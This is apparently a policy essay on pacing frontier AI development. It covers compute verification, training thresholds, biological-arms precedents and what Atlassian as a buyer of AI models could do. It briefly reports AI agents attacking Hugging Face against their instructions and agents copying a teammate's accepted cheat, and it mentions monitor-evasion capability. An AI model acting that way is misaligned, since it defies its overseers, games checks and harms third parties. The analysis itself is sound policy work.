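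Inspectors would first need a register of chips, built from the manufacturers' sales records. They would then match the registered chips to data centres, and look for undeclared data centres using satellite images and electricity data. On site, they could compare serial numbers with the register and check that nobody had moved any chips.

All this would reveal where the chips were, but not what they were being used for. The same chips can run an existing model for customers one day and train a new one the next. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the same snapshots.

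*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to get past all six. If they were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance of all six missing it would be 1 in 64. But many of these technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

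In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) also argue that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that more access can often make up for this. For example, they suggest that a government without tamper-proof chips could send people to inspect the building. That makes checking a political problem as much as a technical one. Two governments could start with crude inspections if both badly wanted an agreement, but a reluctant government could always say that the technology wasn't ready.

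The inspectors would also have to look well beyond the famous developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the world's 16 million AI chips at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The rest belonged to companies such as Google and Meta, or served other users. New capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a register would go out of date quickly.

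### The trouble with 10^26

Chip counting works best if dangerous models need enormous computing power. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that such models may need less than outsiders had assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including some that set records.

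An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days. A data centre with that many chips would be large and expensive and would draw roughly 45 megawatts, but it would hold only 0.2% of the 16 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of the world's chips, the remaining 1% would be enough for five such runs at once.

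Enforcing a slowdown gets harder each year because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, about 5,400 chips could do the work of the 32,000 after one year, and about 900 could do it after two.

The figure also matters for laws already in force. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Read literally, this definition excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the law if it has trained one model above that threshold, but the duties attached to each frontier model would not cover its models below it. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, poses systemic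 risk.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, one user called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on checking computing power, because a country might soon be able to train a dangerous model on chips nobody was monitoring. Another replied that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities require. "Most" Claude models doesn't mean all, and the strongest may well have used more than 10^26. That is a fair reply, but a higher requirement would delay the problem by only a year or two if efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate.

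Governments could respond by setting a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also ban research into more efficient training, which could otherwise make even that limit ineffective. This deals with the problem but has serious drawbacks, since a regulator would have to watch thousands of small clusters and tell scientists what they may not study.

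A slowdown could also limit what models can do instead of how much computing went into them. Pachocki's limits rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit, and OpenAI's own models illustrate one of them. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Such a limit might also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe.

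Kaplan would combine several measures: the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are much closer to what people are worried about, but they are difficult to measure. The title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Testing unreleased models also requires inspectors inside the company. A rival government can count chips from a distance, but the count is becoming less informative, and the more informative tests need a degree of access that rivals are least likely to give each other.

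### Two precedents from biology

Scientists have paused dangerous research before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that someone might accidentally create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. The moratorium had no legal force, but researchers seem to have observed it. It ended in February 1975, when scientists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the following year.

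The moratorium succeeded because it was narrow and had a clear end. It covered a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, in a field small enough for many of its leaders to meet in one place. Most of them worked for public institutions and relied on public grants. Berg wrote in *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008) that scientists could speak freely then because they worked in public institutions, and that commercial interests had since made such a meeting harder. Pausing is much harder for an AI developer with investors and a rival three months behind than for a biologist with a grant.

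The Biological Weapons Convention required far more, and it was an agreement between governments. Countries that joined promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

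The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The equipment was also easy to explain away, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons. Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia did not admit to it until 1992. That a defector revealed what the treaty had no means of detecting is a good argument for the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues recommend.

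A secret AI programme would be easier to find than Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, as long as it needed 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts of electricity. If it needed only 900 chips, it could fit inside an ordinary data centre, and its owner could plausibly say that the machines were answering customers' questions.

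## What can a company that buys AI models do about the pace?

Atlassian can't count chips or block training runs, as governments could in principle, so Mike Cannon-Brookes was right to say "We cannot control that" if he meant only his own company. But companies often influence things they don't control, and "There's nothing that we can do" would be false if Atlassian had even a little influence over the pace. How much it has depends on what it buys and how easily it could buy something else.

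### The models behind Rovo

Atlassian uses models from at least six developers. It lists four families of open-weight models (Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-oss, Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron) and three that run on other companies' servers (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini). Atlassian's *Rovo data usage and privacy* also lists models from Mistral, a French developer. Software chooses a mix of models for each job, so a customer using Rovo may not know whose model is answering.

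Atlassian has deliberately made it easy to switch between AI models. Its own engineers can use more than 20 models from at least five providers through a single interface, so they don't have to learn a new one for each provider. According to Stanciuc, Cannon-Brookes told 20VC, a podcast hosted by the investor Harry Stebbings, that Atlassian looks for the model that suits each task while keeping the cost to customers low.

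Atlassian also fine-tunes some open-weight models, which means training them a little further for a particular job. Cannon-Brookes doesn't call the results Atlassian's own models, and he is sceptical of companies that call fine-tuned models their own. He said most of those companies have fine-tuned a Chinese open-weight model for one job. He thinks "the jury is really out" on specialised models generally, because few keep beating the latest general models on price and performance.

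An unusual argument for a pause is that Atlassian's fine-tuned models would stay useful for longer if frontier developers stopped for six months, because a specialised model loses its value when a better general one arrives. Atlassian's most demanding products would gain less. According to the company's *TEAM Q4 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), frontier models power the Jira Coding Agent, which turns a task written in Jira into code for a person to review.

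OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply the three hosted families, and the heads of all three companies had endorsed pacing a few weeks before Cannon-Brookes spoke. Atlassian therefore wouldn't have to persuade its main suppliers that slowing down is a good idea. But the suppliers also say they can't slow down much unless their rivals do too, so a customer that wanted to help would do better to work on that obstacle than to threaten to leave.

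### Why Atlassian runs no Chinese models

Cannon-Brookes told Stebbings that "we don't use any Chinese models in production" because there is "some customer pushback in some places". He said customers object only to Chinese models, not to open models in general.

Objections from some of Atlassian's more than 350,000 customers were enough to keep one country's models out of its products, though no law required it. So Cannon-Brookes knows from his own business that buyers can change what a company does. He gave this interview in Amsterdam, where he had also told journalists that the course of AI was outside his company's control.

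Although the customers changed what Atlassian does, there is no sign that they influenced Chinese developers. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro later the same month. A developer that gives its weights away may lose very little when one company declines to use them. The customers' demand was also easy to meet, since Atlassian had good American and French models to use instead. If customers asked Atlassian to buy only from developers that had stopped training more capable models, it might have no frontier supplier left.

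Cannon-Brookes doubts that even the present refusal will last. He thinks companies will find it very hard to keep turning down a model that is cheaper and gives better results if they know what is in it. He also claimed, without giving evidence, that many American models are trained partly on Chinese ones and that their developers don't disclose it. If he is right, customers can't be sure they are avoiding what they object to. Buyers who insisted on safety would have the same difficulty, because they would have little reason to trust a supplier's promise unless an embedded evaluator or somebody similar could check it.

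### The weight of one customer

Atlassian doesn't publish what it pays each model supplier, so this is only an illustration. Atlassian (2026) reported revenue of $6,572 million for the year to June 2026. Suppose it paid some share of that to Anthropic in four equal quarterly payments. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (*Fortune*, 2026).

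| Assumed share of Atlassian's revenue paid to Anthropic | Payment per quarter | Share of Anthropic's quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $16 million | 0.1% |
| 5% | $82 million | 0.5% |
| 15.5% | $255 million | 1.5% |

The last row is deliberately extreme. Atlassian forecasts a gross margin of about 84.5% for its 2027 fiscal year, which leaves 15.5% of revenue for the direct cost of providing its products. That also has to cover ordinary hosting and customer support, so no single model supplier could get all of it. (AI that Atlassian's engineers use for their own work would probably come out of a different budget.) 24/7 Wall St.'s *Atlassian Q1 2027* (2026) gives Atlassian's revenue for the same calendar quarter as Anthropic's as $1.77 billion. Using that figure barely changes the result, raising the payment in the middle row to $89 million.

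At 5%, losing Atlassian would barely affect Anthropic, whose revenue grew by about 47%, or roughly $5.4 billion, from the previous quarter. At that pace, growth would replace Atlassian's $82 million in about a day and a half.

Twenty customers of that size would account for about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, and its managers would certainly notice if they left. But they would probably switch to OpenAI or Google, which would punish one developer without slowing the industry, unless customers made the same demand of every supplier.

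### What a customer could ask for

Atlassian's agreements with its model suppliers already forbid them to store or train on the prompts that Rovo sends, according to an employee's answer on the company's forum (Christine, 2026). Atlassian could ask for safety terms in the same way. A supplier might agree to admit embedded evaluators, to tell customers promptly about serious incidents, or to keep an existing model on sale for a year after replacing it. The last term would also protect Atlassian during a pause, since the company could go on using the models its products were built around.

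No supplier would let a customer worth half a percent of its revenue decide when it may train models. But it could grant a request for incident reports with little effort, and once it has written a clause requiring them for one customer, it can easily offer the same clause to others.

Under Atlassian's existing terms, its AI suppliers don't keep its conversations, which causes a small problem for auditing computing power. Dean and Larsen admitted that inspectors using their auditing scheme can't see what chips are doing for such customers. Atlassian has good reasons to protect its users' documents, but it could let its suppliers share totals with an auditor, such as how much computing power its requests used, without revealing what anybody wrote.

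Atlassian could also choose suppliers partly on safety. With one interface to many models, it could send more work to developers that give evaluators access and less to those that don't. It would have to compare them carefully, because leaving Anthropic for a more reckless developer in protest at the pace of AI would make matters worse. Sending routine work to small open-weight models would take some revenue away from frontier training, and Atlassian already has a reason to do that when those models are cheaper.

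A company that buys AI models has the most control over when it releases its own agents. On 11 September, the day before Dario Amodei's essay appeared, Woollacott (2026) reported a launch for software teams in *Atlassian introduces 'always-on' capabilities for agentic development workflows*. Less than four weeks later, Atlassian announced Rovo Work, a mode for long tasks. Jamil Valliani, Atlassian's head of AI product, told Dotson that choosing it means "giving Rovo permission to go and actually unleash itself fully".

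Atlassian could have delayed either launch for more testing, and nobody in Beijing or San Francisco could have stopped it, so "Will we slow down? No, we won't" describes a choice. A delay would do little to slow frontier training, though it would slightly reduce demand for the models. The shareholder letter reports a rise of more than 400% in one quarter in calls through the server that connects outside agents, such as Claude and ChatGPT, to customers' work in Atlassian's products. Protecting Atlassian's customers would be the better reason to delay a launch.

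Publicly supporting legislation is probably the most useful thing a company that buys AI models can do. A boycott costs money and affects only one supplier, while a law would also bind that supplier's American competitors. Application companies can lobby for a law together, whereas an agreement to stop buying from a developer might invite a lawsuit. They would also be unusually credible witnesses. When a frontier developer asks for rules, people suspect it of trying to keep rivals out. That suspicion would be harder to sustain against Atlassian, which has no frontier model to protect and would give up some product improvements in a slowdown.

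### "The accountability is with Mike"

Atlassian has much more control over what happens once an office is using a model. On 6 October it introduced the Agentic Multiplayer Protocol (AMP), a set of controls for people and AI agents who share the same projects. Ang reports that each agent gets a profile and a named owner, so colleagues can see who is responsible for its edits. The customer's administrators assign the agent's identity and decide what it is authorized to do.

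AMP extends controls that Atlassian already had. When the company opened a test version of agents in Jira in February, the agents had to work within Jira's existing permissions and approval steps, according to TechInformed. Atlassian has since given administrators a live list of every agent, showing who built it and where it is running. Administrators can also let staff use agents but not build new ones. These controls are sensible, but when Casanova and other Forrester analysts wrote about Team '26, the event where Atlassian announced the list, they still warned that governance was "struggling to keep up" with agents.

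Cannon-Brookes thinks the person who uses an agent is accountable for its mistakes. If he uses ChatGPT to change a document, he told Ang, "that's Mike using ChatGPT", and "the accountability is with Mike". He thinks software shouldn't record that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, made an edit, because a person used Codex to make it.

This is a good rule for an office. An employee who knows she will have to answer for an agent's work is more likely to check it, and she shouldn't be able to excuse a mistake by blaming the AI. But she can't check what she can't see. Atlassian's *AI Interaction Guidelines* tell designers to "never make people babysit an agent" while also asking for independent quality checks and a clear record of who made each change. If Rovo works alone for hours, she may learn of a mistake long after it has done damage. She is still accountable, but by then the record mainly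 helps her repair the damage.

The rule also puts ultimate responsibility on the end user, who has the least influence over how the model behaves. Mike didn't train ChatGPT and can't inspect its training. If it misbehaves in a way no careful user could have expected, the developer that trained it and the company that built it into a product surely deserve some of the blame.

AMP deals best with fairly ordinary dangers. An agent without permission to open a salary spreadsheet can't send it out. If an agent deletes the wrong project, a colleague can find out whose agent did it and what else it touched. Limiting permissions would also contain some misaligned behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went ahead even though they knew their instructions forbade it, so a technical barrier is better than an instruction, provided the agent can't break through it.

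However, agents that work in teams could pick up bad habits from each other. Atlassian wants agents to contribute what they learn, so that "whoever comes next starts with better context". In Vaid's experiments, agents nearly always cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid didn't test Atlassian's products, but a Jira project where a busy manager has approved an agent's cheat looks similar. AMP's records would at least help the manager find out which agent cheated first.

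None of this affects a model still inside the developer's laboratory, so no Atlassian administrator could have set permissions for the OpenAI prototype behind the July attack. AMP also cannot correct aims that a model acquired in training, slow recursive self-improvement, or stop someone else from using the same model to attack a hospital. The calls for pacing are mostly about those dangers.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

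Even if Atlassian could do something, Cannon-Brookes might reply that its contribution would make no difference. Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did the research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he doesn't.

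People also excuse themselves by saying that their contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with an example. A hundred villagers each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch, and a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now every bandit can say that nobody would notice the loss of a single bean. Glover thinks it is absurd to let them all off. Each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, even if that share is too small for anyone to notice.

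Atlassian's half a percent of Anthropic's revenue is like a single stolen bean in Glover's bandit case. If customers' money is paying for a dangerously fast race, the smallness of one customer's payment doesn't excuse it. But the bandit case doesn't rebut the scientist's excuse that someone else would do the work if he refused. If one bandit stays at home and another steals his share of the beans, the villagers still get no lunch. Similarly, if Atlassian stopped buying, a developer with more demand than chips would sell Atlassian's share of its computing power to another customer. Glover accepts that this excuse sometimes succeeds, but only after counting the side effects of refusing, such as the example it sets.

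In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that a small contributor should care about the average effect of her action, even if it usually has no effect. Suppose a butcher orders chickens 25 at a time. Most purchases don't affect the next order, but every 25th triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know her place in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to die, so on average her purchase causes one death.

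The same arithmetic can make a mere letter of demand from Atlassian look surprisingly powerful. Suppose a developer would delay its next training run by 90 days if 20 customers of Atlassian's size insisted. If Atlassian had a 1 in 20 chance of being the customer that tipped the decision, its demand would delay the run by an average of 4.5 days.

But that greatly overstates the chance. A shopper doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold since the last order, whereas Cannon-Brookes probably has a fair idea of how many software companies are demanding a slowdown. If only two others are, Atlassian won't be the twentieth, and its demand will have no direct effect on the training run. Kagan's argument would matter much more to a company that knew 15 or so others were about to make the same demand.

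In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky objected to Kagan that some harms have no precise trigger. Perhaps no particular customer's complaint changes a board's mind, and the pressure builds up gradually. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that people can help bring about a result that doesn't depend on any one of them. If ten people push a stalled car that eight could have moved, all ten help. Roughly, her condition for helping is that the effort might still fail, partly because too few people take part.

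Support for a pacing law fits that condition well. Congress might fail to pass one partly because too few businesses asked for it, so Atlassian could help by asking, even if its own request wasn't decisive. A lone boycott fits much less well because it wouldn't be part of a joint effort. The statement "There's nothing that we can do" doesn't distinguish between being unable to settle a question and being unable to help. Atlassian clearly can't settle the question of pace, but nothing in Cannon-Brookes's reported remarks shows that it can't help.

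### The coal company

In 2022 Cannon-Brookes rejected a very similar excuse. AGL Energy, an Australian power company that relied heavily on coal, produced about 8% of Australia's greenhouse gas emissions. Australia produced about 1% of the world's, so AGL's global share was under 0.1%. Other countries were going to keep burning coal whatever AGL did, so people could have told him that he had no control over the climate.

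That February, AGL rejected a takeover offer from Cannon-Brookes and the investment firm Brookfield. AGL planned to split in two and put most of its coal power stations in one of the new companies. Cannon-Brookes thought the split would keep the stations burning coal for longer. In May his private investment company, Grok Ventures, disclosed that it had acquired about 11.3% of AGL, a stake worth roughly A$650 million, and he campaigned publicly against the split.

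The split needed 75% of the votes cast, so just over 25% could stop it. If the owners of 60% of the shares had voted, opponents would have needed just over 15% of all the shares, and he already had three-quarters of that. AGL abandoned the plan on 30 May, before the vote, and its chair and chief executive announced that they would leave. In September it brought forward the closure of Loy Yang A, a large coal power station in Victoria, from 2045 to 2035. He plainly made a difference, but he can't take all the credit for the earlier date, because other shareholders had also opposed the split and coal power was becoming less profitable.

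His situation with AI is similar in some ways. Both dangers are global, each country can point to others that won't stop, and his company's share of the problem is tiny. In 2022 he evidently didn't think those facts settled what he should do.

But closing a coal power station helps even if other countries do nothing, because each tonne of carbon dioxide not emitted reduces warming a little. The benefit is smaller if another coal plant replaces the lost electricity, though wind and solar can supply much of it. A slowdown by one AI developer may achieve far less, since a single reckless rival could still cause the catastrophe. A more capable model is also harder to replace than a unit of electricity.

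The biggest difference is that Cannon-Brookes could buy votes in AGL. Atlassian's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic presumably give it no say in how they train their models, and an 11% stake in either company would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also knew exactly what he needed under AGL's 75% rule, whereas there is no announced threshold for how many unhappy customers it would take to delay a training run. The nearest equivalent in AI is legislation, because the number of votes a bill needs in Congress is also known in advance. He could campaign publicly for those votes, as he did among AGL's shareholders.

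## Who else opposes slowing down, and what does each side stand to gain?

Mike Cannon-Brookes could campaign for a pacing law, but by the time he spoke in Amsterdam, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, President Trump and the Trump adviser David Sacks had all rejected a coordinated slowdown. Some of them think slowing down would do harm, and some think each company should choose its own speed without a law. Cannon-Brookes reportedly gave a different reason, that the matter is "out of our hands", which is hard to reconcile with what his allies say.

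### "As fast as we can"

Huang wants the industry to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He had argued for this on 15 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, just after Dario Amodei argued for pacing. Huang said a company that finds a product unsafe should stop and fix it, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

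Huang considers safety the top priority, but sees it as an engineering problem. *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026) reports him saying that good enough testing would make the risks manageable, and that a company can hold back a product it hasn't confirmed is safe. Taken literally, this rule might have kept Anthropic's July models off the market, which is more than Amodei has asked for. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment in those models, some of which were already on sale.

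Huang also told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero. A few weeks earlier, he had said that AI developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). The two statements are compatible, because a company can lose control of a model without the world ending. For the same reason, Huang's claim wouldn't rebut Amodei even if it were true, since Amodei's forecast was about a botnet and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

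For Sacks and Trump, the harm of slowing down would be losing to other countries. Sacks said in January that he worried "we could lose the AI race" if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws (Fortune, 2026). Trump told reporters in September that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Cannon-Brookes also appeals to rivalry between countries, but he concludes from it that nobody can slow AI down. Trump and Sacks think the United States could slow down but would be foolish to. Their warnings against slowing down would have little point if it were impossible.

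The belief that no company can slow down alone is most common among people who want a slowdown. In July Axios described a consensus among AI developers that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". The developers concluded that everyone should slow down together, while Cannon-Brookes took the same belief as a reason for Atlassian to carry on.

### Free to slow down already

Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March and still chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. He answered Amodei's essay almost immediately. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, and that if superintelligence worries them, they can simply "agree not to build it". He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or for an approval process that would override product liability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's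 former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

Sacks is right that each company can slow down by itself. OpenAI paused some of its training twice, and Anthropic postponed a training run until January. But if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to build something, they would be forming what he calls a cartel. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Sacks can consistently tell each company to stop on its own, or he can tell them to stop together and support the legal protection they would need. Stopping alone achieves much less, because rivals slow down only partly.

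Sacks would leave the rest to the courts. In a Bloomberg interview, he agreed with former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan that AI companies are liable for unsafe products and could even face criminal cases, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). The European Union is also relying more on liability. From 9 December, its strict product liability rules will cover software, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless.

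Liability is a good incentive when the company can pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion risks an accident that would cost other people $5 trillion. A court can take no more than the company has, so the company would pay for at most a fifth of the harm and has too little reason to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. The problem is worst for the largest accidents, which the calls for pacing are mainly about.

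In August, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Commercial aviation is one example.

Sacks is open to some checks, despite his slogans. He told Bloomberg that standards for transparency and auditing were a good idea if the auditors were truly independent. That is close to Amodei's first step, although Sacks doubts that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, is independent enough. He also thinks fear of AI "is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

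### Zuckerberg and Benioff

Zuckerberg expects AI safety to come mostly from the market. On 15 September he wrote that developers have a natural incentive to make their models safe because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". He gave the example of Meta, which held back its Muse agent for several months over safety and security, and wrote that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He later told NBC that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

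The delay is good evidence that a company can put safety ahead of a launch date without a law requiring it. The market argument is weaker, because customers mainly punish a product for harming them, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not asked them to do anything. A customer might even prefer a ruthless agent that gets results by harming other people.

Meta's own history is awkward for Zuckerberg's argument. In August it agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general, who alleged it had misled people about the harm its platforms could do to children and teenagers. If the allegations were true, demand for the product did not prevent the harm. The settlement supports Sacks's argument a little, because the threat of a court case eventually made Meta promise changes, including a daily limit for teenagers.

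These men also opposed a voluntary check. In May Trump backed off an executive order that would have let developers volunteer their best models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the order, and Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk led a last-minute push against it, according to Fortune (2026). They may have feared that the test would become compulsory, but someone who thinks safety should be voluntary ought to find a voluntary test fairly easy to accept.

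Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, is the best comparison with Cannon-Brookes because he also sells software to offices. After interviewing both Amodei and Huang at Dreamforce, he said AI developers can set their own pace and must be held accountable, according to *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026). Benioff's position is closer to Zuckerberg's than to Cannon-Brookes's because it assumes that somebody controls the pace. If Cannon-Brookes meant that nobody controls it, Benioff, Sacks and Zuckerberg all disagree with him.

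### Slow, smooth and fast

Not everyone who wants rapid progress opposes pacing. Venkatesh Rao (2026) summed up his essay *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts a soldiers' saying, which means that rushing leads to mistakes that take longer to correct than the time saved.

OpenAI's experience over the summer fits this argument well. The two training pauses after its accidents lasted 25 days in total, and its research also faced wider delays. If better isolation beforehand would have taken a week, OpenAI lost time by hurrying.

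If a developer believed this, it would slow down for selfish reasons, as Huang and Zuckerberg would like. But one company's accident can also delay its competitors. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 nuclear reactors, although German operators had done nothing to cause the disaster. An AI developer that wants steady progress therefore has a reason to care how safely its rivals work, but it can't make them safer through its own caution.

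### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf opposes Amodei's plan for a different reason: he thinks AI companies shouldn't write the rules for their own industry. He agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and he believes Amodei is sincere. He would also reject the broadest version of Cannon-Brookes's claim. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", Karpf writes, because regulation changes what is profitable for companies.

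Karpf's best argument is about the salaries of embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for $80,000 will sooner or later apply to Anthropic, and may not want to offend a future employer. If Anthropic's funders paid the evaluators as much as its staff, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

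METR's record is better than the comparison to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, suggests. METR publicly called one of Anthropic's risk reports far from adequate. But Anthropic could have vetoed that review, so Karpf is right that an evaluator needs the government's authority behind it.

Karpf also says that Anthropic calls only for rules that give it an advantage, such as tests it already runs. His claim, made in September, fits Amodei's November proposals less well, because Amodei suggested a wait between models several times longer than Anthropic's own.

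Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. That view fits pacing at least as well as a pause. The poll doesn't show which policy people would accept, or whether they were thinking of misalignment or of their jobs. Americans were already more pessimistic about AI than most of the world in 2025, according to the Edelman Trust Barometer.

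Politicians tend to notice what most voters want, so the poll is evidence against the idea that nothing can be done. It is much weaker evidence about the risk, because a majority can be wrong about how dangerous a technology is.

### What faster AI does to Atlassian

Richardson reports in *The world-leading AI company just threatened one of Australia's great tech successes* that, early in 2026, OpenAI executives told potential investors the company's AI would replace software sold by Atlassian, Salesforce and others. OpenAI supplies Atlassian with models, so it was raising money by promising to replace a customer's products. Atlassian's shares fell by 20%.

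Investors mainly worried that customers might use AI to write their own version of Jira, or might employ fewer people. Atlassian charges for each user, so if a customer cut its staff by 20%, Atlassian would have to earn 25% more from each remaining user to keep the same revenue from that customer. By March its shares had lost more than half their value since January and cost about $75, compared with over $450 in 2021, according to heise's *Atlassian CEO*.

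That month Cannon-Brookes announced the layoffs. In a message to staff that Atlassian published, he wrote that the company's approach was not "AI replaces people", but that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend AI didn't affect how many people it needed in some areas. About 900 of the 1,600 jobs were in software development and similar work. To move money into AI and sales, Atlassian expected to spend $225–236 million up front on severance and related costs, or more than $140,000 for each job.

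In August, Atlassian announced a quarterly operating profit of $211 million, after a loss of $28 million a year earlier, and its shares rose by as much as 39% in after-hours trading, Dina reported. The shares had been down 32% for the year, so even at that peak they were about 5% below where they had started. Cannon-Brookes said he would buy up to $250 million of the shares. In February he had paused a share-selling plan that had been running since the company listed on the stock market in 2015.

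AI helps Atlassian because agents need information about the company that uses them, and Atlassian has that information. Its Teamwork Graph records who does what in each company and has more than 200 billion entries. More capable agents can do more with these records, so better models from OpenAI or Anthropic could make them more valuable. Better models also improve Rovo and the coding agent. But they make it easier to write a substitute for Jira, and may leave fewer employees to use Jira.

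A slowdown would give Atlassian more time before its suppliers could replace it, but would delay some of the products it has promised. Amodei told the Dreamforce audience that companies use perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that AI could already provide. If that is roughly right, a company that helps offices use existing models could do well out of a slowdown, so it isn't clear that Cannon-Brookes has a financial interest in faster AI development.

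He does have an interest in making Atlassian sound fast. He was speaking at a conference for customers, two months after investors had rewarded him for growth, and he had promised to buy up to $250 million of Atlassian shares with his own money. It would have been strange for him to say there that the company was slowing down.

He also stands to gain from where people look for the danger. The News International reports that he sees trust as the main issue, and that his solution is to put agents inside Atlassian's software, which can track what they do. Ang reports that he thinks the hard part of putting agents to work is the interface and accountability, not the model. Atlassian sells interfaces and accountability, while other companies make the models. He may still be right, but Karpf makes a very similar complaint about Anthropic, that it recommends the safety measures it already has.

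### What the other opponents stand to lose

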